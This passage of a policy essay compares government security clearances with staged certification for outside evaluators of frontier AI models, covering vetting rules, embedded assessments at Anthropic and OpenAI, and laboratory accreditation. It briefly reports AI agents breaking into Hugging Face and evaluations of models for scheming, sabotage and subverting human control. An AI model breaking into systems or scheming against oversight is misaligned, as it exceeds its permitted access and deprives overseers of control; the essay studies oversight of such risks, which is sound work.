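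In 2004, Congress set a target for agencies to decide at least 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days. In late 2024 and early 2025, DCSA was taking roughly eight months for a Top Secret case and less for a Secret one. The backlog rises and falls, so those figures are only a rough guide to the wait in late 2026.

### Clearing the company

Harrow also needs a facility clearance. The rules for contractors, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, again require a sponsor with a real need. A small evaluator can't get a facility clearance in advance to attract clients, because without a classified contract in prospect it has no sponsor.

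DCSA, which handles most of these cases, checks that Harrow is organised under US law, is located in the United States and has a record of honest business. Harrow's senior executive, its security officer and the person in charge of guarding against insider threats all need personal clearances. Harrow can hold a facility clearance without approved safes, rooms and systems if its staff will work only at a government site, but it needs them to store classified papers or run classified computers in its own office.

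The next test concerns foreign ownership, control or influence. A company fails it if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it uses it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Harrow has to declare, for example:

- any foreign holding of 5% or more of its shares
- foreign citizens on its board
- debts to foreign lenders
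- any single foreign source that provides 5% or more of its revenue

Suppose Harrow declares that a Singaporean fund owns 8% of the company and has no right to a board seat. The board could probably satisfy DCSA with a formal resolution excluding the fund from classified matters. If the fund could appoint a director, Harrow would need a security agreement with cleared US citizens on the board. If the fund owned the whole company, it might have to hand its voting rights to cleared Americans whom the government approves. Harrow isn't eligible until it and the government agree on a remedy.

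This is much more precise than anything published for AI evaluators. A developer with no interest in classified work could still borrow the declaration form and add its own questions about rivals.

### What government evaluators require of their own staff

The UK also has several levels of vetting. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), formally a pre-employment check rather than a clearance, covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. Above it, in ascending order, are the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), Security Check (SC) for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) for regular access to top secret material. DV includes a long interview about the applicant's private life. MOD Police's *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)* describes the process as an "ongoing dialogue" about risk that lasts as long as a person holds clearance.

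AISI tests unreleased frontier models for the British government, but according to its *Careers* page, not all roles require vetting. CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV at least ten. For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities and sponsor their visas.

AISI's cyber team does highly sensitive work. It tests how well models can break into networks, and it recently tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release. AISI's *Expression of Interest* for the team requires a criminal record check and BPSS for every recruit. AISI has a "strong preference" for people who could pass a CTC, and asks for higher clearance only for jobs that need it. A person could therefore work on the British government's pre-release cyber tests with no clearance above the baseline, although AISI may reserve some tests for cleared staff.

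In its early lessons, AISI instead describes controls on what each employee can see. It divides staff into groups by role, each with a list of named members and only the access it needs. It gives each major AI company and each pre-release test its own code name. Specialists regularly try to break into its systems. These controls resemble the role inventory of a staged procedure more than a clearance regime.

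The US counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks and to coordinate with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. Neither that description nor the centre's May announcement of new testing agreements sets out a clearance rule for its staff.

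NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across government take part. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Anyone who handles the classified parts needs a clearance under the ordinary rules. However, the split between classified and unclassified work suggests that the US government also thinks much of the testing for dangerous capabilities can be done without classified information.

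### The two regimes side by side

| | US government clearance | Staged certification |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A person or a company | A person or company in a particular role |
| Question asked | Can we trust them with national secrets? | Can they do this task safely and well with this access? |
| Evidence used | Personal history, records, interviews, intelligence; for companies, ownership too | Screening, declarations, security tests, logs and finished work from a trial |
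| Who decides | A government agency | The developer, or an outside body it accepts |
| Foreign nationals | Barred from full clearance, with rare limited exceptions | No general bar, though a host or the law may impose one |
| Moving to another host | Agencies generally have to accept one another's decisions | None, unless hosts agree to share records |
| Appeal | Written reasons and a chance to reply, often a hearing | Only what the contract provides |
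| Legal penalties | Prison for lying on the form or disclosing secrets | Loss of access, a lawsuit, prison for theft of trade secrets |
| Renewal | Continuous vetting | A fixed expiry date, with a new review before access widens |

Government clearance and staged certification differ less in their criminal penalties than they appear to. Under US law, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. Passing on national defence information usually carries a maximum of ten. An uncleared operator who steals model weights therefore already faces serious punishment. But lying on a clearance application is also a crime, so prosecutors can act before anyone leaks a secret.

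Government clearance, like staged certification, grants access by degrees, though people sometimes describe it as all-or-nothing. The US system has several levels, an interim form, and extra compartments that admit people to single programmes. Companies can hold facility clearances with or without permission to store documents, and a foreign citizen with rare expertise can sometimes get a "limited access authorization" for specific information. Need-to-know narrows access further, task by task, and an agency can suspend anyone's access while it investigates. Unlike staged certification, clearance has no trial in which good work earns promotion. A Secret holder advances to Top Secret when a new job requires it and a deeper investigation finds nothing disqualifying, not by handling Secret documents well for two years.

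Clearance and staged certification both consider a person's past and current conduct. Another common account says that clearance judges loyalty and reliability from a person's past, while staged certification judges competence from supervised work. This is closer to the truth but incomplete. Someone who mishandled files last month can lose eligibility for clearance under the guideline on protected information, and continuous vetting is meant to catch what people do after they pass. Staged certification also looks at people's pasts when it screens them before the trial.

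Clearance and staged certification differ in how they treat competence. None of the 13 clearance guidelines covers whether Harrow's biologist can design a good experiment. If METR had stopped at its inflated first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, nobody would have lost a clearance over it. The government judges its evaluators' competence separately, when it hires them or awards a contract. In staged certification, the same panel reviews both the security record and the quality of the work.

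The two regimes also start from different presumptions. An adjudicator looks for reasons to say no, and a lack of information can be one. Britain has residence rules because investigators need a past they can check. A researcher of impeccable character who arrived in London 18 months ago would usually fall short of the two years required for SC. A trial creates new evidence, so the same researcher could build a record in a few weeks, but so could the spy in Marlow. A developer will therefore learn more from a trial if it worries mainly about careless or mediocre evaluators, but would want a government's files if its main worry is hostile states.

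### Delay, nationality and dependence on one government

A developer may release a model within weeks of finishing it. AISI expected its quickest tests to take one to two weeks, including the report, and its deepest ones to take several weeks. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days. If a Top Secret investigation takes eight months, it has to begin long before the model arrives.

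One way to reduce delays is to clear people beforehand. Once Harrow's biologist has a clearance, most other agencies have to accept it and are supposed to do so within days, so she waits once rather than before every test. Marlow would have to repeat its nine weeks of trials at each new developer unless the developers shared records. Clearance could therefore be faster for work with several hosts over several years. But it requires a sponsor and steady classified work, which AISI and the US national laboratories can offer but a ten-person nonprofit that tests three models a year usually can't.

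Stein and colleagues think a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI audits if the risks prove as serious as those of nuclear power or aviation. They surveyed 11 people in the field, including some at AI companies and regulators. Their estimates suggest that expert testing of one model for specific dangers could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom the government can call on quickly. A government could also sponsor the pool's members for clearances, which would get around the sponsorship problem for small evaluators.

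Nationality is the more serious objection, because planning cannot remove it. Full US clearance requires citizenship, so requiring it of every AL2 or AL3 evaluator would exclude nearly all foreign researchers, whatever their skill. British rules depend less on citizenship but have a similar effect at the highest levels of clearance. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post that paid at most £51,465 and required eligibility for DV, which usually takes ten years' residence. AISI's cyber team, by contrast, pays £65,000 to £145,000 and considers applicants of any nationality.

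Defenders of the restriction can point to a real risk, since a hostile state can threaten even a loyal evaluator's parents if they live there. That justifies asking about foreign ties, but citizenship is a poor substitute for asking because a citizen may have parents in the same town. Under the US guidelines, foreign influence is a concern for citizens too. AISI's hiring suggests a more proportionate rule of requiring clearance for tests that use classified information and letting uncleared specialists do the rest.

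Some white-box roles would still be hard to place under that rule. An interpretability researcher needs no state secrets, but could help steal a model that a foreign government wants. For such a role, a developer might want a government to check the person for links to foreign intelligence without granting a full clearance. Britain's lower vetting levels show that a state can check people for purposes other than access to secret documents. The government would at least have to tell the developer when not to admit someone, and that person would need some way to challenge the decision.

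Clearance also lets one government decide which outsiders can examine the most capable models. That government might exclude a critic or keep a finding secret for reasons unrelated to safety. The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it, with no outside check on errors. It also objects that the order has no public criteria for "trusted partners", so nobody can assess whether an organisation should qualify.

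Secrecy has already limited what the public learns, if one report is right. Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, wrote in June that the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models. The halt cannot have been complete, because NIST later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. An exception for Chinese models would still leave the public without reports on American ones.

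The Federation would keep the classified tests but split the roles. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the work independently, and cleared agencies would make the final decision, as they do when the government authorises cloud services. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the security agencies. These changes would make errors easier to catch and refusals easier to contest. The system would still depend largely on one government, since Washington also funds the research centres.

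An international arrangement might make it harder for a single government to suppress a finding or exclude a critic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, with the power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. But a British clearance does not by itself give its holder access to American secrets, so the members would still need to agree on whose checks each would accept. They would also have to decide which classified tests to share, and a government is likely to be most reluctant to share those that reveal most about its own weapons and intelligence.

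## The case for letting each developer admit evaluators by its own steps

A developer owns its model and controls the accounts, so it can admit an outside evaluator on whatever terms they both sign, without waiting for governments to agree on clearances. The largest developers have kept that choice for themselves in their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage their models' risks. Charnock and colleagues quote three of these frameworks. Anthropic's provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and in the third OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". None of this wording obliges a developer to admit a particular evaluator or open a particular system.

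### The developers' argument

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how one developer decides what access to give evaluators. By default, OpenAI gives them models that it intends to release. If a test requires more, it may provide a helpful-only model or non-public information, under strict security measures. Access therefore depends on what the evaluator is testing, which follows the principle of least privilege.

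A developer has good reason to choose its evaluators carefully, because if one leaks its training methods, a competitor gets what the developer spent years working out. An outside certifier that had approved the evaluator would lose only some of its reputation.

This is true of commercial losses, but much of the harm from a leak could fall on people outside the company, such as the victims of a weapon made with a stolen helpful-only model (one that never refuses requests). A developer that considers only its own losses might guard its architecture closely but take less care over who can use such a model. Its incentives are therefore a better reason to trust it to protect trade secrets than to protect the public.

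Developers also argue that they know which material is sensitive and which is useful for a given test. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune it into a serious biological or cyber threat. It ran the fine-tuning itself because few organisations outside the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and skills. Over several weeks, it sent outside assessors records of the test runs and details of its method, and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

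An outside body with a fixed list of access levels might have insisted on fine-tuning rights that the assessors could not use. OpenAI's solution, having them review experiments that others had run, probably got more useful work from them. But this is a poor way to discover an attack that nobody tried, and OpenAI itself decided that the assessors didn't need to run their own experiments.

Speed is a more convincing argument. In March 2026, Anthropic admitted one METR employee for three weeks. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops and desks. No public body set a standard for such work in those seven months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this gap. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the same point to NPR in November and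 said it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learned. Somebody has to try an arrangement before anyone can write sensible rules for it, and only a developer can let evaluators into its offices.

However, the developers' speed was not entirely voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI later linked its November programme to the commitments it had made in the White House accord. Developers can clearly widen access fast, and narrow it just as fast, but the events of 2026 don't show that they would widen it without public pressure.

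### From remote tests to desks in the office

Before 2026, evaluators mostly worked remotely. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and some of its own test results. It offered not to retain evaluators' data if they needed that. Cyber and biology testers could use the model with and without its safeguards, and METR and Apollo also had access to its chain of thought. Taken together, this access was roughly AL1.

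OpenAI published excerpts from the contracts for such tests. The excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including anything the evaluator creates with them. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. The excerpts are much vaguer about security. They require the evaluator only to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information. An evaluator could sign that without knowing whether it needed hardware keys or locked rooms, though OpenAI may set such conditions separately.

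This kind of testing has continued alongside the newer arrangements. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Apollo compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

Early in 2026, METR also began to examine how companies use their models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR sent each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public details could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a developer was about to release a model.

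#### The first visits, March to August

The March pilot at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic took a limited risk, since it had to supervise only one outsider and the pilot had a fixed end date. METR still found monitoring weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had missed.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had only two days at OpenAI, which then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

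They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". OpenAI had tripled the investigators' time, but they were still short of people and access. A developer that measures openness by days on site can therefore be badly misled.

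#### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. Altman then made his own pledge. Neither pledge specified who the evaluators would be, how long they would stay, or which systems they would see.

Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models in training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. It said that many details were still undecided.

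Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. The total therefore doesn't measure how much evaluation Anthropic will get.

ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for developers other than Anthropic. This creates a security risk, because Faculty's staff could learn one developer's secrets and then work inside a rival. Separate teams and cooling-off periods would reduce that risk. Neither company's announcement mentions them, though the details may come later.

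OpenAI set out its own approach on 22 September. It rests on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence supports the case and whether its staff kept to the conditions. It proposes grey-box access for tests of safeguards.

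A developer can sensibly decide what an evaluator needs by looking at the claims the evaluator will check. If OpenAI claims that a model never tried to disable its monitoring, the evaluator needs the monitoring records. But an evaluator admitted to check a list of claims may have no right to investigate problems that nobody thought to make a claim about.

#### METR at Anthropic, October

Anthropic's October agreement with METR is the broadest of the year. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement, so METR's team should be able to follow problems for longer than the pilot's three weeks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level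 access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Reports differ on the limits METR works under. CNA writes that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic can remove the same three categories from METR's publications. Both may be true, but they would affect METR's work differently, because a team that can see the architecture but not write about it can still take it into account in its conclusions.

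Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that a team of six is large enough. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. He argues that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some unread. That seems right, and it is a reason to add staff before opening more systems.

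#### Four agreements at OpenAI, November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). The agreements vary widely. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and misalignment means behaviour that the model's developer did not intend.

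| Assessor | People and time | What OpenAI opens | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning and reward records, monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI can withhold material that is infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
| METR | A first phase covering one training run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and misalignment monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
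| Transluce | A team on site for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

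Apollo Research has to test whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, whether evaluations can provoke them into it, whether they have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the Apollo team had already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent such scheming. OpenAI therefore had a record on which to judge Apollo.

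OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't selected.

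Restricting interviews to an approved list of employees makes sense if the worry is that evaluators will learn trade secrets in casual conversation. But an employee with a safety concern may not want to raise it through the company, and the list is least useful for finding such employees.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and supplies the devices they use on site. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, then to the board committee that oversees safety. OpenAI's general protocols for these assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

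Goodfire's arrangement differs from the others. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The blogger thezvi thinks it looks like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to independent evaluation, so a developer could reasonably use different admission criteria for it.

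thezvi also points out that none of the four projects has the main job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI had put such a check in its September document, where it asked whether staff had kept to the conditions of a safety case. The November agreements are useful pilots, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI also runs an access scheme with published tiers, for users rather than evaluators. It announced the scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Someone who wants to fix a software flaw and someone who wants to exploit it often use identical wording when they ask a model to find it, so the scheme uses information about the person asking to decide how much help the model should give.

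An ordinary customer gets the standard safeguards, and OpenAI may route a suspicious request to a less capable model. A security professional can verify their identity online and then work with fewer interruptions. A company can ask its OpenAI representative for trusted access for its whole team. Researchers who need more capable or more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI added further tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they work in cyber defence. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for the highest tiers.

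Verified users still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. OpenAI monitors automatically for violations and can restrict or close an account. The scheme therefore has an entry check and several levels of access, which OpenAI can withdraw.

However, its checks were designed for customers. Marlow, the hypothetical cyber evaluator, could verify the identity of all ten of its staff without revealing that a rival developer had invested in it, or that its operators kept attack code on a shared drive. Verification also gives users access to a model, but not to training records or the developer's offices. Users gain more access by proving more about who they are and what work they do, whereas staged certification would also require them to complete a supervised trial.

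The scheme does show that a developer can publish routes to sensitive capabilities and use them for far more people than it could negotiate with individually. A similar scheme might help OpenAI's evaluators. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, said he had seen external auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements to their access.

### Which of these are staged certification?

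None of the 2026 arrangements clearly has both the written criteria and the review that staged certification requires, though some come much closer than others.

Anthropic's new system for evaluators comes closest. It is developing three tiers:

- **Narrow investigations.** Evaluators examine a limited question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Wider information.** They see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions.
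- **Employee-like access.** They work inside the company with similar publication rights. Only METR has reached this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

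This looks a lot like a trial followed by a review. Anthropic has published some entry requirements, such as expertise in how evaluations go wrong and holding no equity in the company under evaluation. But "will consider" is not a criterion for promotion, and press accounts of the tiers describe what each one unlocks but not how an evaluator moves between them. If SecureBio stays in its current tier, outsiders won't be able to tell whether its work was weak, its security was poor or its findings were unwelcome. A written standard is more important because promotion brings the freedom to publish without approval.

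METR's access to Anthropic is better described as a bilateral relationship that grew than as staged certification, though it looks staged in hindsight. METR reviewed several of the company's risk reports, sent one person for three weeks, and then got six people inside. Each step gave Anthropic more evidence about METR's conduct and skill, and Anthropic may have relied on that record when it chose whom to admit. But the last step followed a public pledge by Amodei, and Anthropic has not presented it as the result of a review that METR passed.

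Transluce's pilot is the most staged of OpenAI's agreements. It has a fixed length and defined limits, and both sides intend to follow it in early 2027 with an assessment that lasts about eight weeks and gives broader access. Transluce's published record of its requests would be useful evidence for a review. But the two sides have not finalised the details of the follow-up, and Transluce has announced no conditions that it must meet first. Apollo will also work in two stages, but the stages divide up the research questions and do not promise wider access for good conduct. The summer visits grew because OpenAI extended an investigation, not because the investigators had met a standard for wider access.

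A developer could turn such deals into staged certification without giving up any control. Before SecureBio finishes its review, for example, Anthropic could write down that SecureBio will move up a tier if it keeps all the material in the approved environment, reports any breach within 24 hours, and supports each main finding with evidence that Anthropic staff can trace. Anthropic could add that unfavourable findings will not count against SecureBio. It would still own the systems and decide what is sensitive and whether SecureBio moves up. Its criteria might be wrong at first, but it could revise them between reviews.

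Written criteria at one developer would not help an evaluator at the next, however. METR got employee-like access at Anthropic in October, but a month later its first assessment at OpenAI was confined to a single training run. Mother Jones notes that METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR's record had hardly changed between the two assessments, so its access depended much more on the company than on the quality of its previous work.

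## The case for certification by an outside body

An outside certifier could carry an evaluator's record from one developer to the next. Marlow, the hypothetical cyber evaluator, needs 45 working days of trials and reviews for AL2 access, so qualifying separately at four developers would take 180 days. If a body that all four trusted ran the first two stages once, Marlow would save 135 of those days. Each developer would still decide whether to give Marlow access to its own unreleased model.

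An outside certifier would also judge evaluators' competence in place of the company under review, which might otherwise pick a weak evaluator to get a gentle review. Brundage and colleagues warn that loose standards invite such "opinion shopping". Certification would only partly prevent it, since a company could still choose the most lenient firm on the approved list, but the list should exclude firms that can't do the work.

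New evaluators would probably gain the most from certification. METR and Apollo Research built up their access through earlier work with developers, but a newcomer has to persuade a developer to trust it, usually without knowing what the developer would require. If the requirements were public, Marlow could fix its problems with file storage before applying. If it failed, it could find out why and try again.

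A certifier can also compare evaluators, which a single developer rarely can. A developer that assigns one evaluator to each question has no second answer to compare with the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This seems the best argument for outside certification, because evidence of evaluators' quality is scarce and every developer could use it.

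### Who would do the certifying

Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme that the evaluation field itself would set up. Its basic tier would cover knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. Harrow, the hypothetical biology evaluator, would want the biosecurity endorsement. An organisation could earn accreditation through qualified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still gain experience by joining audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis.

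Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, an "auditor of auditors", that would set baseline standards, check auditors' work and fine them for serious violations. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A government would have the final say on the new body's standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries to attract experts. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single country controlled it.

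Competent staff and sound quality management don't guarantee that an evaluator will protect what it sees. For sensitive access, the programme would also need to check the evaluator's security and ownership. Otherwise, each developer would have to do this itself, and the programme would save less time than intended.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is more cautious. It covers assurance for AI of every kind, including frontier models, and compares three ways to raise quality:

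- certify or register individual professionals
- certify the processes they use, such as a bias audit
- accredit the firms

The government chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. It had found that existing certificates in AI assurance were hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

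Work on the first option has begun. A consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills needed for assurance work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, while AISI and the National Physical Laboratory lead on innovation and measurement.

Certifying individuals is a sensible start for the wider market but would be less useful for deciding who gets sensitive access. A certificate for Harrow's lead biologist would cover her skills, but not who owns Harrow or where it stores a model's answers. UKAS is also developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Certification to that standard covers how a company organises its work with AI, but not whether it can test a dangerous model.

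### How laboratories earn accreditation

Laboratories in other fields have gone through staged admission for decades. Two international standards cover most of the bodies that resemble AI evaluators. ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories, such as one that measures lead in drinking water by a fixed method. ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, such as a firm that examines boilers and must use more professional judgement.

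An AI evaluator may do both laboratory work and inspection. Marlow's 100 cyber tests resemble laboratory work because they have set tasks and scores that another team should be able to reproduce. An embedded assessment, which uses documents and interviews, looks much more like an inspection. The two require different skills, and a single certificate would not distinguish between them.

A laboratory applies for accreditation for a list of specific tests, called its scope. Assessors from the accreditation body read its procedures and records, then visit and watch its staff carry out a test. This last step is called a witnessed assessment. The laboratory has to correct any serious faults before it gets a decision.

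A laboratory seeking accreditation also takes proficiency tests. An organiser might send the same water sample to 20 laboratories and compare their results with the known amount of lead. A laboratory that got the wrong result would fail, even if its records were in order. After accreditation, the assessors return at intervals, and the laboratory can apply to add tests to its scope.

Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards, adds another stage. Commercial laboratories evaluate the products, and a national body oversees their work and issues the certificates. In some countries, a new laboratory has candidate or provisional status until the national scheme accepts a trial evaluation.

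Oversight continues after accreditation. In the United States, a laboratory has to complete one commercial evaluation a year under the supervision of the national scheme, which assigns points for the issues it finds, according to NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP*, so the laboratory's ordinary paid work also serves as its proficiency test. An AI certifier could do the same with little effort, since it would only need to examine closely one real evaluation a year from each evaluator.

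### One laboratory's path in Canada

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* (2025) sets out an admission procedure in a few pages. A company first gives the Cyber Centre its name, its location and a contact. The Cyber Centre then tells the company whether the programme is accepting new laboratories. If it is, the company has to meet six sets of requirements.

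| Requirement | What the company has to show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | It meets ISO/IEC 17025 for IT security testing | Standards Council of Canada, with the Cyber Centre |
| Conflicts of interest | Neither its managers nor a parent company can sway results, and its advice to clients doesn't compromise its evaluations | Cyber Centre |
| Security | It has passed a government screening of the organisation and can protect vendors' information | The federal procurement department; the Cyber Centre can assess the safeguards itself |
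| Premises | It has a permanent office in Canada, with room for an evaluator and a government observer | Cyber Centre |
| People | At least two evaluators based in Canada hold certificates from the Cyber Centre | Cyber Centre, by exam after a tailored training plan |
| Technical skill | It has completed a trial evaluation | Cyber Centre |

The trial is a real evaluation of a commercial product. The company finds a sponsor (usually the product's vendor) and settles the business terms itself, but the Cyber Centre must agree that the product has enough security features to be a fair test. The Cyber Centre then examines some of the work more closely than it would for an established laboratory. It checks whether the team can complete every part of the evaluation, record its evidence, answer the Cyber Centre's queries, write the final technical report and work together.

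The Cyber Centre takes into account that a laboratory's first evaluation is also a learning experience. If the trial succeeds, the sponsor benefits because the product goes on the international list of certified products. If the evaluation stalls because of the product or its sponsor, the Cyber Centre may ask for another trial, depending on how much of the laboratory's work it saw. If the laboratory performs badly, the Cyber Centre doesn't approve it.

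The trial also counts as the proficiency test for accreditation, so the company can't complete its accreditation before the trial. Once it has met every requirement, it signs an agreement with the Cyber Centre.

Approval lasts only while the laboratory keeps meeting the requirements. The laboratory must report a change of ownership or management, or the departure of a qualified evaluator, within ten working days. The Cyber Centre can withdraw approval if the laboratory fails to correct a fault within a reasonable time, or if it damages the programme's reputation through poor evaluations or misuse of the programme's logos.

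The Canadian rules don't specify a fee for laboratories or say how long the trial takes. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency waived the application fees for its Common Criteria scheme in March 2019 until further notice, according to CSA's *SCCS Updates*. Staff time is likely to be a larger burden than fees. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which Common Criteria certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms avoided it because of the expense. Those figures are for certifying products, but a Canadian trial is a full product evaluation, so a new laboratory could plausibly wait about as long.

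Marlow's nine weeks look short by comparison, but a laboratory does its trial only once for the whole national scheme.

In 2019, CSA counted 30 nations that recognised one another's Common Criteria certificates, which saves a firewall maker from repeating its evaluation in each country. But the certificates apply only to products, so a laboratory in Singapore that wanted to work in the Canadian programme would still need an office in Canada and two certified evaluators there. Governments have accepted one another's results more readily than one another's assessors, and AI developers may do the same.

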